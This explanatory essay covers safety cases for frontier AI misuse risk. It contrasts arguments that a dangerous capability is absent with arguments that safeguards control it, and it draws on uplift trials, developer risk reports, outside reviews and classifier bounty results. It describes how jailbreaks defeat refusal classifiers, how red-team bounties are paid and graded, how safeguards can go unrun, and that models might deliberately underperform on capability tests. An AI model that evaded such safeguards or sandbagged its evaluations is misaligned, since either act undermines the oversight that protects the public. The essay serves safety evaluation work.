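# Evidence that a known AI risk is controlled, as opposed to absent

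## Two ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have to decide before each release whether the model could help someone do serious harm. Much of the public evidence concerns biological and chemical weapons. A company can argue that a release is safe in two ways. It can argue that the model is too weak to help someone who wants such a weapon, or that the model is strong enough to help but the company's safeguards prevent that person from getting the help. In both cases the company concludes that the risk is low, but different evidence supports each argument and different discoveries would overturn it.

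Suppose someone with little training in biology asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. A weak model answers every question but adds nothing to what the person could find with a search engine. A later model could explain the difficult steps, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, runs a classifier (a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous), and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. In both cases the person ends up without a weapon, so that outcome alone doesn't show which model they used.

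### The terms

The refusal training, the classifier and the account closures are safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit a harm the AI system could otherwise cause or assist. The would-be weapon maker is part of a threat model, which is a description of who or what might cause the harm, by which steps and with what resources. For example, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assume a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and they count an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

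Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the safety engineering tradition, gives the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill always remains and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, uses "potential risk" for the risk a system would pose without any mitigation. The weak chatbot has little potential risk, while the guarded one has a great deal but only a small residual risk if its safeguards work.

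Under the same standard, contractors must eliminate a hazard if they can. If they cannot, they may turn to engineered protections, and after those to protections that depend on people. By that ranking, a model that cannot help an attacker is better than one that could but is guarded. But elimination is difficult in a general-purpose system. Feakins and colleagues trace dangerous knowledge to the training data, which is too large for a developer to clean completely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable future systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add that removing a dangerous ability from a model has so far proved elusive and may damage too many of its beneficial uses.

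Engineers set out the reasons for accepting a residual risk in a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's standard defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The ministry's more recent guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the definition almost word for word. Under the standard, a system with some remaining risk counts as safe if that risk is tolerable and reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

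An absence argument is the claim that a system would not cause a harm even without safeguards. Its main form is called an "inability argument" in the literature. A safeguard argument is the claim that a system could cause a harm but its safeguards keep the risk low. Most authors call this a "control argument".

### Four categories of argument

Both names come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the arguments a developer might use into four categories. It illustrates the categories with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

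| Category | Claim | Why the diamond is safe | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | Absence |
| Control | The system could not cause one, given the measures around it | The robber is in jail | Safeguard |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal | Not absence; authors differ on the rest |
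| Deference | Credible AI advisers vouch for the system | The head of the security service vouches for it | Either, depending on what the advisers vouch for |

A developer who argues that a system is safe because it is trustworthy concedes that it could cause harm, and so can't claim that the risk is absent. Whether the argument then counts as control depends on how one classifies refusal training, and authors disagree about this. Clymer and colleagues put resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse) under trustworthiness. Shah and colleagues put refusal training under control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists refusal training among "intrinsic" arguments, in the same entry as the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies it.

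That last grouping combines two things that a decision-maker needs to keep apart. Measures can be classified by what the model could do if they were removed. Refusal training is a safeguard by this test, because a model that refuses still has the dangerous knowledge. Shah and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, or further training, easily removes current safeguards from a stolen or published model. Unlearning tries to erase the dangerous knowledge itself. If it worked completely, the model would have no such knowledge left to safeguard, although the 2024 framework of Clymer and colleagues lists unlearning under control.

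Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, contrasted inability arguments with control arguments and expected that developers would have to move from the first to the second. Their sketch of an early safety case uses an inability argument, in which the model cannot do serious harm even if it tries because it crosses none of a list of capability thresholds. If abilities keep growing, models will cross the thresholds, and the developer must then argue that the abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues also warned that there were no well-established methods for supporting a control argument in 2024, and that the stakes would be higher by the time anyone depended on one.

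Google DeepMind uses the same two arguments for misuse. Shah and colleagues describe an inability safety case, which relies on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a control safety case, which relies on safeguards and red teaming. A red team is a group that the developer employs or rewards to find a safeguard's weaknesses by trying to defeat it. The capability tests show whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming shows whether they are sufficient.

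In both capability tests and safeguard tests, testers try to misuse a model and see how far they get, but a capability test should be run with the safeguards off. A tester who leaves the refusals in place learns very little about what the model can do, because a weak model and a strong one can refuse in the same words.

### What each argument makes small

Clymer and colleagues, in their 2025 misuse case, build the yearly risk out of the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success would do. Splitting the chance of success in two shows where the arguments differ:

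> expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then causing harm × size of harm

Some attackers might succeed without any AI system, so the third factor should count only the system's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The expression is also a simplification because real safeguards often slow an attacker down without stopping the attempt.

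A developer making an absence argument sets the second factor to one, as if there were no safeguards, and argues that the third is tiny. A developer making a safeguard argument accepts that the third factor is substantial and argues that the second is tiny. Neither argument is much concerned with the size of the harm, which depends more on things like public health measures, though the threat of losing an account or facing the police may discourage some attempts.

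Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. The weak model has no safeguards and raises each attempt's chance of success by one in a million, which adds two expected deaths a year. The guarded model would raise that chance by one in a thousand, but only one attacker in a thousand gets past its safeguards. That also adds two expected deaths a year, so the two releases are equally safe by this calculation.

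The expected toll is the same if either argument is wrong. It is 2,000 a year if testers missed an ability and the "weak" model really adds one chance in a thousand, and also 2,000 if everyone can get past the guarded model's safeguards. But different discoveries would lead a developer to revise each estimate.

### How each argument fails

An absence argument fails if testing missed an ability. Testers can't safely ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. These tasks may be poor substitutes, the testers may fail to draw out what the model can do, or a sufficiently advanced model may deliberately underperform. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. The first scores would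 have been poor evidence that the ability was absent.

An inability case also fails if the system gains the ability later, which may happen when users train the model further or connect it to better software. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at easier versions of the dangerous task. They say capability tests can be strong evidence but scale poorly, because a model good enough to do half of all paid intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Once the model gives real uplift without safeguards, as in their 2025 example, developers can no longer make an inability case.

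These problems don't defeat a safeguard argument, because it assumes that the model has the dangerous ability. If a model hides its biological knowledge from testers, the argument that it lacks this knowledge fails. The concealment matters much less if the developer assumed the model had the knowledge and put safeguards in place.

But a safeguard argument can fail in three other ways. One is that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The developer is again claiming inability, this time that people are unable to defeat the measures. Clymer and colleagues likewise give control arguments the same structure as inability arguments, and both kinds share a weak point. The red team has to be at least as good at finding attacks as the people it stands in for, who may be far more numerous and have months to try. A method that one attacker finds can also spread to others who could never have found it.

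The safeguard may also not be running, in which case an attacker needs no clever technique to get past it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Results showing how well those classifiers resist attack would not apply to that traffic. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has a similar effect, since a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks.

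Finally, the threat model may have left out a route to harm. A developer might guard well against a novice with a chatbot but never consider a trained chemist who needs help with one step. This kind of omission can also weaken an absence argument, because testers will have tested for the wrong abilities. The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a separate top-level claim for each of the three problems: that the system adds no serious risk by any other route, that the safeguards keep risk from the known route below a threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place while the system is in use.

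A model that cannot help with a weapon cannot do so in any product, so an absence argument holds wherever the model is used. A safeguard argument depends on the product around the model, so a company that builds someone else's model into its own system needs its own argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics firm that wants to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, on which they could build a control argument, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

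### Why a quiet record settles little

Developers and their critics both sometimes appeal to the fact that no catastrophe has happened. In the invented example, the weak model and the guarded model would each lead to 0.0002 successful attacks a year. Each therefore has a 99.98% chance of a year without one, so observing such a year would not help anyone tell which of the two models they had.

A year without a successful attack is also weak evidence that the safeguards work. If the safeguards were completely broken, the guarded model would lead to 0.2 successful attacks a year on average. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of a year with none would still be about 82%. It would take about fifteen such years in a row to shift the odds by a factor of twenty in favour of working safeguards, and no model stays in service unchanged for that long.

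A catastrophe traced to the model would be strong evidence against either argument, but the absence of one is only weak evidence for either. Testing that finds no problems is somewhat better evidence, but it is still limited. Clymer and colleagues note that a deployed system usually receives many more inputs than its evaluators tried, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. Feakins and colleagues object that too many AI safety cases rely on the developer having found no problems at the point of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

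Records of what the safeguards did are more informative than the mere absence of a disaster. If a classifier has blocked a thousand requests for help with a weapon, people were asking for that help and the classifier was running. But the log alone isn't enough to determine whether the blocked answers would have helped them. Somebody has to test the model with its safeguards off to find out.

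## Capability tests and human trials: when absence can no longer be claimed

Testing a model with its safeguards off produces only a score. A developer who argues that a risk is absent must still show how that score relates to what real attackers could do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for cyberattacks.

### From a threat to a score

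The developer begins with threat models. Goemans and colleagues build each one from an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind critical national infrastructure. They want developers to pick the scenarios that demand the least skill, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

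The developer then turns each threat into proxy tasks. For this example, Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The developer also needs some reason to think that skill in the exercises corresponds to skill in real attacks. Experts can provide that reason, or the developer can test people of known ability on the same exercises.

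Finally, testers run the tasks, with the model alone or with a person using it, and compare the result with a limit. In the template, the limit is that a non-expert using the model must not do as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The argument then rests on a claim specific enough to check, that the model did not beat the apprentices' score on a particular set of tasks.

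Goemans and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to foresee kinds of attack that have never occurred. They propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release and revise the safety case if one appears. Even an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous may therefore need evidence from deployment.

All of this assumes that the testers try hard to draw out the model's abilities, using a version that does not refuse. In the running notes on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much of the models' ability.

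### One threat, two arguments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes both an absence argument and a safeguard argument about the same threat, that an individual or small group of modest means could use a model to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by the protections around them. It argues that models with only the basic protections, ASL-2, add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker has full access to them. The most capable of these was Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model overall at the time, had the stronger ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic's case for it depends on those safeguards and their record in use.

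The clearest evidence for treating a controlled risk differently from an absent one comes from a trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the others worked with a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

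| Group | Score | Multiple of control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 | | 2.8 |

Neither model reached the threshold, yet Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards at its release in May 2025. In a later post on biological risk, Anthropic called this a precautionary decision. Because of better test results, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training try to develop biological weapons.

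The margins of error help explain the decision. The threshold, a multiple of 2.8, corresponds to a score of 70%. The range for Opus 4 runs from 50% to 76%, which includes the threshold, while the range for Sonnet 4 stops at 53%. This treats the control group's 25% as exact, and any uncertainty there would widen both ranges. To claim absence, a developer needs the top of the range to fall below the threshold, but for Opus 4 the midpoint was below it and the top was not.

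Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models for Anthropic over three days, with and without the usual refusals. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain points on the way to a weapon, although it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. They considered Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

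Nobody showed that Opus 4 could enable a novice to build a working weapon, and every trial participant who used it had at least one critical failure. Anthropic stopped claiming that the model could not help, without claiming that it could. That seems the right burden of proof, since missing safeguards could contribute to a mass killing, while needless ones mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists.

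Some other tests in the February report give less support to the absence argument. Human experts score 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model than Sonnet 4, had already scored 39.7%. Because even the supposedly safe models beat the experts, the test can't show that any of them is weak, and Anthropic reports it only to follow the trend. On one of two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 against a limit of 0.8, and Anthropic still kept that model at ASL-2. Clymer and colleagues had asked for a margin of safety in such arguments, and the margin here was only 0.04. On the other task, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, well below the limit.

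### Why an old result stands in for a new model

Anthropic never ran the planning trial on Opus 4.6. The figure given for it in the February report is from Opus 4, a model several versions older. Since Opus 4, the company has required ASL-3 for any model whose general ability, as judged from automated tests, is similar or greater. It reserves the expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which protections apply.

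This makes sense as a way of choosing between two levels of protection. If Opus 4 needed ASL-3, then a stronger model does too, and another trial would not change that. But it doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 could help an attacker who got past its safeguards. The 2.53 is at best a lower bound, and nobody knows how far above it the newer model would score.

Even a new trial would leave many questions open. Anthropic says it has difficulty judging from strong test scores how much a model would help with a real project lasting months. The company is also unsure who the attackers would be and how much skill they would have. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn through lab work rather than from instructions. If the lack of it is the main obstacle, a model that writes better plans may add little to the danger.

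*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this obstacle and may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One bomber is limited evidence about living pathogens, but the case shows that a determined individual can sometimes get further than such assessments assume.

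### The change of argument across the industry

Within about three months of Anthropic, other large developers also stopped claiming that this risk was absent. The AI Lab Watch blog recorded the change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). OpenAI dropped the claim for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and for GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind dropped it in August for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as did xAI for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Each company said that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons, and that it had added safeguards in response.

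According to the same post, the companies had never properly shown that the previous generation of models, such as Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro, lacked these abilities. If that is right, the concession came later than the evidence warranted. For Sonnet 4, the planning trial at least partly addresses this criticism, and it is better evidence than a score on virology questions.

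By late 2026 Anthropic was using the safeguard argument in its product line. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched in November, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

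Developers still argue that some risks are absent, but now for weaker models or more demanding threats. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release, Anthropic uses two thresholds. The model meets CB-1, which means it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but not CB-2, which would mean it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards against the first danger and, "with some uncertainty", on the model's limits against the second.

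In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they had reservations about the evidence. Much of it came from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In an automated test of biological sequence design, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Models tend to do better on hard tasks when given more resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had arranged outside review for some other risks.

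As with Opus 4, being unable to rule out a risk was enough to change OpenAI's plans. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities.

### An absence argument under review

An argument that a risk is absent can be weak even though it involves no attackers and no safeguards that might break. In May 2026 an outside reviewer found that one of Anthropic's absence arguments did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument, from another part of the February report, concerns automated research. If AI systems could do the work of top research teams, technology might advance too fast for governments to manage, and AI systems with dangerous goals could do far more damage. Anthropic rated this risk as very low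 because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any key field.

Anthropic's own tests no longer helped it much in ruling out the risk. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. A score above 0.6 doesn't show that the model does match one. Anthropic still argued that the risk was absent despite this score, whereas in biology it had added safeguards to a model that scored below a threshold.

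Anthropic had no usable test, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the February report, none of them thought this was more likely than not.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of its main objections was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would give the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even if everyone chose it, the risk could still be large.

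Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only the answers that imply high risk can only shift the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected the company to correct the text.

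The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff were told in the opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own randomised trials of AI tools that people are poor judges of how much these tools affect their work. METR considered the small sample a lesser problem.

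Some of METR's objections would stand even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field, without arguing that automation would come there first. It also focused on full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacing junior staff would not rule that out.

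METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is better evidence here than for bioweapons, because many researchers would like to automate their work and some would presumably have announced it if they had succeeded. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the February report.

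Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem before the review. In February it said that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. In response, it wrote a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, even though it did not think the model had crossed the threshold that would require one.

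### Saturated tests and changing thresholds

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher. Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability were saturated by August 2026. Axios quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal system, because those tests no longer measured improvements. Saturation particularly weakens an argument that a risk is absent, because a model just able to solve the test's hardest items gets the same top score as a far more capable one.

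Developers can write harder tests. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents, describes one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic collected problems its staff had already solved and measured how often a model could find the root cause. It estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Both scores are below that level, but models could reach it within a few releases.

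Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the first version in 2023 relied on tests fixed in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

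Anthropic made two further changes between its February and August reports, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on each. The first, in May, concerned new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build such a weapon, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet the new threshold, a model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to do what otherwise requires one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change because the new threshold better tracks the threat the company is worried about.

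That argument has some merit, because "significantly help" is vague and many useful scientific tools would satisfy it. But Anthropic says in the August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people, yet do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have had trouble claiming that the dangerous ability was absent.

The second change, in July, concerned the threshold for automated research. Under the current policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic decided in July that the speed test would not be met if progress continued at its old pace only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere, since that trend might just continue. It wanted the threshold to mark the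 start of a runaway acceleration, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Mowshowitz accepts the research threshold, although he finds it harder to parse. He considers the weapons threshold a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it leaves out other routes to a new weapon. More generally, if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, he now expects the developer to move the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to be cautious about a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks they should sometimes honour a threshold even when they believe the case shouldn't count, because they committed to it in advance to guard against rationalising under pressure to release.

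He thinks thresholds should be much harder to change, especially when a model is about to cross one, but not impossible to loosen, because then nobody would dare to set a strict one. That seems right. A revision can be an honest correction, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a convenient one when the company making it also runs the tests and wants to release the model.

### Setting the strength of the safeguards

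Capability tests are still useful after a developer concedes that a model might be dangerous, because they help identify which kinds of help the safeguards must block. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer nearly all the requests it should refuse, especially those that don't reduce the quality of the answers. If one good session were enough, brief lapses in the safeguards would matter much more, and Anthropic says it would have less confidence in them. A trial that varied how long participants had access to the model could test the assumption that novices need prolonged help.

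The test results also affect which attackers the safeguards must stop. For models at the first weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against individuals and small teams. For models that could replace rare specialists, it recommends measures that would stop even well-funded, well-staffed groups. A model's measured ability therefore determines how capable the red team should be.

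Finally, the tests indicate how often a safeguard can be allowed to fail. In the invented example, the guarded model would raise an attacker's chance of success by one in a thousand, and one attacker in a thousand got past the safeguards. If its successor raised that chance by one in a hundred, keeping the expected toll the same would require safeguards that let through only one attacker in ten thousand. The score of 2.53 for Opus 4 can't be used in that calculation because it compares the quality of written plans, not the chance of a successful attack, and it is also for an old model. In its policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but that standard stays fixed while the models become more capable.

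## Attack tests: measuring how hard a safeguard is to defeat

Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones can be checked only if somebody can measure robustness. Developers usually do this by inviting people to attack a safeguard and recording how far they get and how long they take. Results such as thousands of hours without a success are hard to interpret because they depend on who the attackers were, what counted as a success and why the attackers stopped.

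### One safeguard in five steps

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards, sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and decides whether the evidence and plan are enough. Anthropic's February 2026 description of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse shows how this works in practice.

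For the first step, UK AISI recommends turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. If users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. Anthropic wants developers to argue that their products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Testers can't check that directly, but Anthropic had earlier made a more specific forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known and working on no more than one day in every five to ten. That is a fairly loose standard for a threat that takes months to unfold, because a patient attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works. Anthropic expected that such jailbreaks would also make the model's answers worse.

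The second step is to describe the safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, but it exempts vetted customers who need unblocked answers for legitimate work. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them. A separate product for people with US security clearances does not require the classifiers. Attack tests of the classifiers don't measure the risk that someone misuses one of these accounts, so the description has to include the accounts.

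For the third step, developers can use red teams, fixed collections of known attacks or automated attackers. UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess this evidence. Anthropic uses outside red teams and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

Developers need the fourth step because people keep inventing jailbreaks and the safeguards keep changing. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. It also regularly sends identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds, to check that all three block the same content.

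The final step is a judgement. Anthropic concluded in February that its models' contribution to this risk was "very low but not negligible", although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its testers found. UK AISI recommends that developers share this kind of justification with outsiders so they can criticise it, and Anthropic published its reasoning with some redactions. But the five steps don't set a minimum standard, so a developer who chooses a weak requirement at the start can satisfy all the later steps.

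### The founding experiment

Later tests mostly follow a design from Anthropic researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes these examples using a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden.

Attackers recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 800 applicants, 405 were invited and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

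To define success, the researchers had models without safeguards answer the same questions. An automated grader listed the key information in those answers and checked how much of it appeared in a participant's answer. A participant's answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average score of the answers from models without safeguards.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions, though nine covered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report covered more than five questions. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

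One report at first seemed to cover all ten, but only because an error in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which had worked. But an attacker would not have cared which part failed, and the researchers concluded that red teams should test the deployment as well as the classifiers.

The system that people attacked was much too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it automatically. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts they had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

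The bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking a system that nobody could have released. The practical version, which had the low costs, had faced only automated tests. The paper's abstract reports the two results side by side, so a reader could easily think they describe the same system.

### What the successors achieved in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely closed this gap. Its final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. In a separate test, participants attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs, using eight questions each time. They rated a flaw high-risk if a single attack method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would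 give.

| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk flaws | Flaws that covered all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

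The final system uses far less compute. It checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final system had been no better than the last generation, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement over the two-stage design in the third row is weaker still, since a system only as robust as that design would have done as well or better almost half the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

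Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the bounty had missed, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in its row therefore applies only to the people who took part in the bounty.

### How pay, access and grading shape a bounty

Anthropic has continued the bounty since May 2025. As of February 2026, approved participants tried to get answers to eight harmful biological questions, and Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 people took part each month. The company uses the programme to measure its classifiers continuously, though this measurement has a limited range.

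The size of the bounty limits how much effort people will put in. At the maximum payout, a jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find earns $450 an hour. One that takes 2,000 hours earns $22.50 an hour, and the participant risks finding nothing. In the original experiment, the payouts came to about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Some people attack models out of curiosity or for prestige, but a bounty is much better at finding jailbreaks that take little effort than ones that take a lot. A terrorist group would not limit its effort based on hourly pay.

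Anthropic also pays something for methods that cover only some of the questions, which keeps people taking part and brings in smaller flaws that might otherwise go unreported. The company looks for black markets in jailbreaks because a higher price there would give people a reason to sell a method instead of reporting it. Anthropic would then receive fewer reports, and the classifiers would look safer.

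The access participants are given makes their task easier in some ways than a real attacker's. In the 2025 experiment, Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had reached the threshold and let them try again. A novice trying to make a weapon would have no such feedback and might not recognise a wrong answer. Participants in the current bounty also get free access to a model to attack, while an ordinary user who keeps trying to defeat the safeguards may lose their account.

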